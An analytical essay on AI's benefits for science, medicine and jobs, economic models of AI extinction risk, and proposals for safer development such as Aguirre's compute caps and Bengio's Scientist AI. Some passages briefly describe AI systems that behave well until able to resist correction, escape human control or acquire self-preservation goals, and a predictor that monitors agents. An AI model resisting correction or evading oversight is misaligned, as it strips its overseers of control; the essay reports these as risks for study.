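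About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. A predicted protein function, unlike a mathematical proof, has to be tested in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that machines can so far run only a limited range of real experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

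To see why this limits the benefit, suppose a project needs four months of reading, analysis and writing, plus six months of experiments. If AI halves the first part, the project takes eight months instead of ten, and even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take six. A longer list of hypotheses could also help by giving laboratories better ones to choose from, but only if someone can tell which are better before testing them. Codreanu and colleagues measured how scientists work but didn't measure how many hypotheses turned out to be true.

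Studies by the other leading developers fit this picture. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In the study's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. That is a forecast, and the study drew on scientists who had already signed up for a ChatGPT plan. For Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), economists examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they found that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest. So at least some of the saved time probably comes from work that wasn't slowing science down.

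AI may also be changing which questions scientists ask. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among some 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. Part of the difference in output may arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner, and most of the papers predate current models. However, the scientists in Google's survey also reported a shift towards safer questions.

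Scientists are producing more papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and described the cap as a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Moderators, reviewers and readers have to sort through all of these papers, which offsets part of the time that authors save.

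### Medicine

The strongest evidence that AI has helped patients comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the high-risk images went to two radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026, *Lancet*) reported a trial in which radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the standard method, with no more false alarms. Women were randomly assigned to one method or the other, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the result. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

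How much the women benefited is less clear. Finding more cancers at screening helps only if early treatment makes a difference, and some tumours would never have caused harm. A better measure of benefit is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, since these are often aggressive cancers that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial has not shown that AI reduces deaths.

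The trial is weak evidence for the benefits of frontier AI because it tested a specialised system that only reads mammograms. It also began in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone could consistently welcome the trial and want to halt all work on general-purpose models.

The evidence on drugs is thinner. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested a drug for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine had used AI, again a specialised kind, both to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups and mainly tested safety.

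General-purpose models have not yet had a comparable success. Hall wrote in September 2026 that the advances in mathematics had not brought anything like the same acceleration to drug discovery or experimental biology. Anthropic has announced a programme to find drugs for neglected diseases, but R&D World reported that the company did not say what it would do with any promising candidates. Turning a promising molecule into an approved drug usually takes many years, so a drug designed with a 2026 model could hardly have reached patients by now. The lack of such drugs is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will eventually produce them.

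### Jobs

AI may harm different people from those it benefits. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. If AI is responsible, it has mostly harmed people looking for work, not employed people such as the scientists who save seven hours a week by using it.

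The two organisations call AI only a possible cause, and their caution seems right. The decline began five months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do little office work unaided. American interest rates were rising at the time, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. AI could still have contributed early on if employers stopped hiring because of what they expected it to do. It may well account for more of the gap now than it did in 2023. Comparing hiring at similar firms that adopted AI at different times would be a better test than comparing the whole country with its own past.

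## How can the benefits of progress be weighed against a chance of catastrophe?

Experience so far can't settle whether to push frontier AI forward, because most of the gains people hope for, and all of the worst disasters they fear, haven't happened. Several economists and philosophers have built models that measure both in the same units. The disaster that matters most in these models is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The arithmetic is mostly uncontroversial, but the answers differ enormously because the modellers make different assumptions about what extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich, whether people not yet born count, and how large the risk is.

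### What research has paid so far

Bush and Polanyi both assumed that research is worth its cost. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) estimated the return by imagining that the United States stops all research and development for one year and then resumes where it left off. The country would save a year's research budget but reach every later level of productivity a year late, so people would be slightly poorer in every future year than they would otherwise have been.

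Let g be the yearly growth of income per person, s the share of national income that goes to research, and r the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit is worth for each year that people have to wait for it. A permanent gain of g is worth g/r today, so

benefit per dollar of research = (g/r) / s

American income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, and research takes about 2.7% of national income. With a discount rate of 5%, the gain from a year's growth is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36% of a year's income. Dividing that by the 2.7% spent on research gives a benefit of $13.30 for every dollar spent.

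This estimate attributes all economic growth to research, which is generous. New ideas often need new equipment before they raise productivity, and including the cost of that private investment lowers the return to $5.30. A twenty-year delay in the benefits would by itself lower it to $4.90. But official statistics probably understate how much products improve, and national income leaves out the value of living longer. Jones and Summers consider about $5 a conservative estimate and think $10 or even $20 is reasonable after allowing for health or for the flaws in the statistics.

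These are average returns, and an extra dollar might earn less than the average one. Jones and Summers doubt it would earn much less, because even professional investors are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, so unfunded projects are probably not much worse than funded ones.

The estimate is a good reason to fund research in general, but it isn't a reliable guide to research that might end civilisation, because anyone who calculates the historical return on science can only do so in a world that science hasn't destroyed. It can still be used to make a rough estimate of how much risk would be too much. If income were all that mattered, a year of research that made every later year 1.8% richer would justify at most about a 1.8% chance of losing all those years. But people would give up far more than a year's income to avoid losing a year of life, so the acceptable risk must be lower.

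### The time of perils

Matt Clancy, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added the danger to the calculation in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024). He assumed that science will at some point let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. In his model, everybody faces a higher chance of dying each year from then on, a period he calls the time of perils. Stopping science for a year would postpone both the perils and the benefits, and he asked which delay matters more.

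A simplified version of Clancy's model follows one family. He estimates that a year of science raises a later person's lifetime welfare by nearly 0.4%, with about 0.125% coming from higher income and 0.261% from better health. Discoveries take decades to spread around the world, so only the grandchild benefits. A dangerous technology can do harm almost at once, so an extra year of peril could kill the child, and the grandchild would then never be born. Because the risk falls on two lives and the benefit on only one, the break-even risk is half of 0.4%, or about 0.2% a year. In Clancy's fuller models, it is 0.13% to 0.15%.

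Clancy compared the break-even level with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 170 participants were experts on particular risks, and half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, debated them and revised them. The superforecasters' answers about engineered pandemics imply that an extra 0.0021% of people would die each year during the time of perils, which Clancy assumes starts in about 2038. The biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385%. That is roughly equivalent to repeating the covid-19 deaths of 2021 every two and a half years, but it is less than a third of the break-even level.

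On these forecasts, a dollar spent on science does between 48 and 326 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Clancy prefers a figure of around 60. Most of the spread comes from assumptions about health and population, but using the experts' forecast of danger instead of the superforecasters' also lowers the return by more than a quarter.

Including the risk of extinction changes this result. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 during the time of perils, and the experts' answers about 1 in 4,375. If the experts are right, faster science is a mistake for anyone who thinks the long-run future is worth more than about 95 to 470 years of the present world's welfare. If the superforecasters are right, the future would have to be worth at least 19,000 such years for faster science to be a mistake. Someone who expects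 civilisation to flourish for another thousand years should therefore want science to slow down if they trust the experts' forecasts, but speed up if they trust the superforecasters'.

Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being closer to the truth. One reason is that the participants who best predicted others' answers, and so presumably understood the opposing arguments, tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. He also thinks that a pause might come too late, because the dangerous discoveries may already have been made, and that faster science might find defences sooner. Combining these judgments, he estimates about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

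A 6% chance can still decide the question. On the experts' forecasts, if the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, the expected loss from extinction is about a hundred times the ordinary benefit of science. Weighted at 6%, that loss is still about six times the benefit. Clancy acknowledges that the bad cases could outweigh the benefits in this way, but he distrusts models that depart so far from historical experience and declines to make the calculation. His own odds also imply a roughly equal chance that faster science would reduce the extinction risk, which might cancel the loss. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers through separate policies, which seems sensible where such policies exist.

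Readers who discussed Clancy's summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, objected mainly to discounting. Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be any guide, so he gives later years less weight. One critic argued that, under even a 1% discount rate, people 10,000 years ago should have preferred a slightly better meal to the existence of modern civilisation. Defenders answered that nobody then could have known what would follow from either choice. This is a fair defence of discounting most distant effects but a weak one for extinction, because extinction's effect on later centuries is about the only one anybody can predict with confidence. Clancy does let readers decide what the long-run future is worth when he turns to extinction, so the objection applies less to his model than to his view that very high values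 for that future are implausible.

Clancy's results support public spending on science more than they support training frontier models. He left out the dangers of AI itself, partly because companies outside the academic system now drive progress in AI.

### When to stop a technology that might kill everyone

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford and no co-author of the estimate with Summers, modelled AI directly. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that running advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but carries a risk d of human extinction each year. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the welfare that a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero. Society should then choose T to make expected welfare as large as possible:

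e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running AI for another year costs d × u(c), the chance of extinction multiplied by what people would lose. It also raises consumption by g × c. Each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to welfare, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). It makes sense to continue while the gain exceeds the cost and to stop when they are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life today is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. The right side compares the speed of growth with the risk. Population and the discount rate cancel out because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

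Jones works through an example with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If today's consumption is set to 1, then u(c) = 6 + ln c. Because u′(c) × c is always 1, the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln c. Suppose that AI brings growth (g) of 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and an extinction risk (d) of 1% a year. Then g/d is 10, and society should run AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. This happens when ln c = 4, or when consumption is about 55 times today's level. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and humanity's chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or about 67%.

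If the risk is 2% a year, g/d is 5, which is below the value of life, so society should never start using AI. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7%, and at 1.5% the best policy is to run AI for about seven years. The best policy therefore shifts from forty years of rapid growth to never starting as the risk rises from 1% to 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Jones calls his own two values "completely made up" and offers them as illustrations.

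Log utility also implies that people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for being 55 times richer, which few would. Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Log utility has a γ of 1, and Jones notes that much of the literature uses higher values. With γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 at today's consumption and 7 at unlimited consumption, so no amount of wealth can make life more than a sixth better than it is now. The value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1. Even with a risk of 1% a year, AI should stop when this value reaches 10, which happens after consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of 4%.

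Longer lives can justify taking a greater risk. Curing diseases and exterminating humanity both change people's chances of being alive, so the benefit of longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer. Jones shows this in another version of the model, where humanity faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking.

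| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption at once, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At the higher values of γ, going from fast growth to unlimited wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate raises it at least fourfold. The case for taking a large risk on AI therefore depends mainly on medicine. But Jones's figures for longer lives seem too favourable to general-purpose AI, because the best medical evidence so far comes from specialised systems, as in the Swedish mammography trial, and because he assumes that death rates would never improve without AI.

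He also assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. This probably makes all the figures too generous. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover. He has a single planner choose for everyone, although his model implies that poor people should accept larger gambles than rich people. He doesn't ask whether anyone may impose such a gamble on those who would refuse it.

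The model also omits the option of making AI safer. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) listed a newer paper of his on how much to spend on reducing the risk. His earlier figures already suggest spending a lot. In those figures, a life is worth about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption.

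Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to allow for a pause in which safety improves. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had returned solutions that were only locally optimal, and a pause was optimal in some of the cases. This ordinary mistake reversed the advice, and a policymaker who saw only the resulting table could not have noticed it.

### Why mistakes that cannot be undone favour going slowly

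In Jones's model, the planner knows the risk from the start, whereas *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a society that learns about it over time. Jones summarizes their result as a case for delay when the harms are somewhat irreversible.

A made-up example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 30 a year if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Adopting it everywhere is worth 8 − 6, or 2 a year on average. Now suppose that a year's trial in a small part of the economy would reveal whether it is safe. A society that waits for the result gives up the 2 for one year, but afterwards it adopts the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 8 a year on average. Waiting is better only because adoption can't be fully undone. If it could,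 society could adopt the technology everywhere immediately and withdraw it if it proved dangerous.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, time passing without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. The best policy is to begin slowly, in the parts of the economy where misuse would do least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. If the possible damage is proportional to how productive the technology is, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, since a mistake would destroy more. In the model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage, and a rule that treats every industry alike generally isn't enough to correct this.

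The argument fits AI well in several ways. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, and a hospital or power company that has rebuilt its work around a model can't easily go back. The argument also fits Astra's release, in which OpenAI let only a few testers use the strongest hacking abilities.

Gradual adoption is less suited to the risk of extinction. It works when small failures give warning of large ones, as the Hugging Face break-in may have done. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction would give no such warning, so years of safe use would be weak evidence about the next model. Acemoglu and Lensman's policy also controls where people use a technology, which doesn't help if the danger arises while a developer is still training or testing it.

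### How much delay is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for both extreme patience and considerable haste, depending on whose welfare he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. A civilisation that spread through the universe could support enormous numbers of people for billions of years, so each year of delay would prevent many possible lives. But extinction would prevent all of them. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years for such a gain in safety, and that safety matters far more than speed.

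In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the benefits and risks only for people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and without some radical change the rest will eventually die too. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He argues that critics who compare it to Russian roulette ignore the fact that people will die without it.

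His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

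The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, so it is an argument against a permanent ban. People who could wait for a safer system would have no reason to accept a risk anywhere near that high. The rest of Bostrom's paper is about how long they should wait.

A simplified version of his calculation shows what determines the length of the delay. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Waiting the first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%. About 2.5% of people die of other causes that year and miss the benefit, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After about nine years, the risk is down to 20%. Another year would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. That only equals the share of people who would die in the meantime, so people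 now alive do best to go ahead at that point.

Someone who counts future generations would keep waiting at the same 20%. By the 2003 argument, two more percentage points of safety would justify a delay of twenty million years, and the deaths of the present generation would barely change the calculation. These two people disagree about whose lives count, so more evidence about AI would not bring them to agree.

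Most of the delays Bostrom calculates are shorter than ten years. They are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, since rapid progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study, and in many of his scenarios the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This strategy assumes that someone can enforce the pause even though rivals have strong reasons not to pause.

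One objection to the 97% figure is that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, so they evidently value the extra years less than the ones they already expect. Bostrom allows for this with a standard adjustment from health economics, which lengthens the delays somewhat. It lowers the limit in the simplest calculation only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much more than 40.

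The figure of 1,400 years is easier to challenge. It is based on the assumption that superintelligence, and nothing else, would nearly abolish ageing. Bostrom accepts that if effective anti-ageing treatments came from another source, including more limited AI, it could make sense to wait as long as 50 years for a safer system. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, although much of the case for haste depends on that likelihood.

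Considering only people now alive also leaves out some of what most people care about. Parents want their children to have long lives, and many people who expect no descendants would still be sorry if humanity ended. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had planned to analyse future generations too, but put this off because the paper was already long. He added that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors.

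Even among people alive today, the best launch date varies. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not survive a ten-year delay, whereas a healthy 20-year-old can wait.

### The number nobody has

All of these calculations take the probability of catastrophe as an input rather than deriving it. Jones invented his. Bostrom ran his models with starting risks from 1% to 99%. Clancy took his from forecasters whose estimates of extinction from engineered pandemics still differed by a factor of about 140 after months of debate.

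Estimates for AI are just as far apart. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert on AI risk gave 3%. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

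In Jones's table, whether to go ahead depends heavily on which estimate is right. If AI brings only fast growth and γ is 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%, so both of the tournament's estimates are acceptable but Ord's is too high. If γ is 3, the experts' 3% is also too high. Ord's estimate becomes acceptable if AI also halves the death rate, but Yudkowsky and Soares's is too high in every case. The comparison is rough because a forecast for the whole century includes futures in which nobody builds such a system, so the risk from building one must be higher than the forecast.

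More debate may not narrow the range. Clancy points out that the third of participants most worried about AI also gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI doesn't affect the risk of such disasters, so some of the disagreement about AI probably reflects how pessimistic people are in general. He suspects the experts are too pessimistic, since gloomy people may be drawn to studying catastrophes. But a good record on short-term questions is limited evidence of skill at predicting something that has never happened, and these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT.

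The risk also depends on what people build and how carefully they build it. A probability of catastrophe that was right for a system tested for years before its release would be wrong for one rushed out to beat a rival, and it would mean very little for an AI tool that can only predict the shapes of proteins.

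## Could AI research aim at useful tools without building AGI?

The danger of a program that reads mammograms has to be estimated separately from the danger of AGI. A society that fears AGI could therefore try to choose which kinds of AI to build, and in what order, instead of choosing how much AI to build. This is a case of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

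Bostrom (2002) named this idea "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. He thought it was probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential, but that governments and funders could affect how fast each technology arrived, and therefore their order. In biology, for example, he argued that they should promote vaccines, sensors and protective equipment, and delay new biological weapons for as long as possible.

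A made-up example shows why the order can matter. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, and each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The risk over those five years is about 10%. Getting the defence three years earlier, or the dangerous technology three years later, lowers the risk to about 4%. Delaying both by three years leaves it at about 10%, because the gap is still five years.

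In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators. Before funding a project, a funder should ask which other technologies it would make safer or more dangerous. Some inventions make a risky technology safer, some protect people from it, and some replace it. Their example of a replacement is low-emission energy, which governments deliberately advanced. A regulator could also delay a risky technology until the protection is ready. This requires foreseeing how technologies will interact and influencing when they arrive, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

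Developing defences before weapons sometimes makes little difference. A defence that doesn't work is no use however early it comes, and nobody can fund defence first if the same discovery enables both attack and defence. Finding software flaws is close to the second case, since defenders need much the same skill as attackers. OpenAI could favour defence with GPT-6 Astra only by controlling what each user could do with it.

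The principle doesn't automatically count against AGI either. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that it might be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help them control superintelligence.

### Accelerationism with and without a direction

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, rejects the idea of slowing technology down for safety. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates. He expects AI to save lives, so he thinks any slowdown will cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". He listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among his enemies. He also cited the economist Friedrich Hayek,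 who argued that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, an argument very similar to Polanyi's case against planned science.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied a month later in his essay "My Techno-Optimism". He agreed that technology has made life vastly better and that delaying it does great harm. But he wanted to speed up technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking information. He called this d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces this aim to the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped besieged cities to try to make aggression impractical.

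Buterin and Andreessen disagree about whether markets will lead technology in the right direction. An air filter protects everyone in a building, but the person who buys it considers mainly their own benefit, so companies will sell fewer filters than society needs. This is a standard argument for public funding, and Hayek's point about scattered knowledge doesn't refute it.

They also disagree about superintelligence. Andreessen treats AI as software that people own and control. Buterin thinks it is unlike earlier inventions because it could displace humanity as the most capable species, and he is willing to consider restrictions on it that he would oppose for other technologies. If he is right, better filters and vaccines will give little protection against an AI that can outthink the people using them.

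### Aguirre's forbidden combination

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) tries to define exactly which AI to stop. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He rates systems on autonomy (the ability to carry out many-step tasks without much human supervision), generality (breadth of ability) and intelligence (expert-level performance). Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but narrow, while a self-driving car is autonomous but also narrow. He thinks systems that are strong in all three are the most dangerous, because they could replace people wholesale and escape human control.

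His rules would allow some such systems if a national authority approved the developer's safety plan before training and the developer guaranteed, before release, that the risk of major harm was below a set level. They would ban any model that uses more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total or runs at more than 10²⁰ a second, until an international agreement lifted the ban. If a developer trained a small model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training would also count towards the total.

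In March 2025, Aguirre set his limit on total training computation above what any trained model had used. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly Aguirre's figure for NVIDIA's H100, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in less than four months.

Aguirre expects liability to work sooner than regulation because legislators can change it without first writing detailed technical standards. People who sue a company normally have to show that it was at fault. Under his proposal, developers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm, however careful they had been, and every company responsible for the system would share the liability. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to the ordinary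 rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably controllable or trained with far less computing than the cap allows.

This would leave a lot of useful AI. Aguirre would keep self-driving cars, protein predictors, modest personal assistants and even very capable general systems that answer questions but don't act. He also wants governments to fund AI tools that rewrite existing software so that people can verify it is secure. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that humanity can wait for AGI until it is safe and still enjoy nearly all the benefits. That is true of humanity as a whole, but people who die before then would miss those benefits.

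The limits on computing would weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer could use about a tenth of the computing to match a model at the cap after two and a half years. He would let an international agency lower the cap in response.

A larger difficulty is that the best models of 2026 probably already meet all three of Aguirre's criteria, since they do expert work in many fields and can act as agents. He wanted to stop companies from building such systems, but governments would now have to restrict products that people already rely on.

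### A system that predicts but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build something close to Aguirre's capable system that only answers questions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues call it Scientist AI. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

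Developers usually train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers people like or tasks it completes. Bengio and colleagues fear that both steps can give a model goals nobody intended, including self-preservation. The Scientist AI they propose would instead treat human writing as evidence to explain. If it read that a drug was safe, it would learn that somebody had made this claim and estimate how likely it was to be true.

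It would also consult many theories at once. The probability it gives to an answer y to a question x, given the data D, is

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) × P(T | D)

where the sum runs over all the theories T. Simple theories that explain the data well get the most weight. Suppose one theory has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% chance that an experiment will cause serious harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies a 20% chance. The combined estimate is 0.7% + 6%, or 6.7%. A system that used only its favourite theory would report 1% and miss most of the danger. Bengio and colleagues would use such estimates to supervise AI agents too, by blocking any action whose chance of harm was above a limit that people had set.

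The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to carry it out. No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make a more powerful system safer. However, people most need the estimates of harm in unfamiliar situations, where the approximation may be poor and the estimates therefore least reliable.

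### Hassabis's laboratory

Hassabis, who co-founded one of the companies racing to build AGI, told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that."

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's CEO, told Abram in early 2026 (*The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*) that in his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked on AGI together, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would have understood each step. He thought this might have taken a decade or two longer, but specialised systems could have given people new medicines, materials and sources of energy in the meantime.

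AlphaFold shows what Hassabis had in mind. When he realised that it could predict a protein's structure in seconds, he decided that DeepMind should work through all 200 million proteins known to science and put the results in a free database. Scientists can use AlphaFold without access to a frontier model, and Hassabis told Abram that more than three million had used it.

Hassabis attributed the change of course partly to language being easier to master than researchers had expected. They had thought it would take up to three more breakthroughs, but existing methods were enough. ChatGPT then became a huge success, and the laboratories ended up in what he called a "ferocious commercial pressure race". He also saw advantages in the race. People can try AI just a few months after the laboratories do, so society gets used to it gradually, and millions of users find faults that internal testing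 misses. A system that stayed in a laboratory for twenty years might reach the public with many of those faults still in it.

He hasn't been consistent about using law to slow the race. In June 2026 he called for "smart regulation" that could keep pace with the technology (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In October, according to 程, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was completely wrong to regulate something people don't yet understand, because bad rules do more harm than none. He may object only to badly drafted rules. But no company can create a patient, cooperative project on its own, and it is unclear what besides law would bring one about.

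### The strongest results came from general models

Even Google DeepMind has moved away from building one tool for each problem. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific work, said that for nine years each project had pursued one well-defined challenge. The company now concentrates on Gemini-based systems that help scientists and will eventually automate parts of their research, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026).

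The breakup of the AlphaFold team isn't much evidence that specialised tools have failed. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the database is still available and that outside researchers have extended the work. John Moult, a co-founder of the contest where AlphaFold proved itself, thought DeepMind had simply achieved what it set out to do. Some of the staff moved to projects on enzymes, nuclear fusion and genomics.

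A stronger objection is that general models have begun to overtake specialised ones in mathematics. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems designed for mathematics together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, a version of Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. In 2026, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models, rather than with a program built for number theory.

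Specialised tools do best where scientists have plenty of data and a clear way to score answers. AlphaFold had both, because laboratories had spent decades determining protein structures and Moult's contest compared predictions with unreleased structures. But researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes. Many scientific problems have less data and no obvious way to score answers, and a general model can bring ideas from other fields to them.

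Advocates of tools can reply that general knowledge doesn't worry them. Aguirre would allow a broad, expert system that couldn't act by itself, and Alpöge guided Claude for months. A system that could only write proofs for a computer to check would be useful even to people who didn't trust it.

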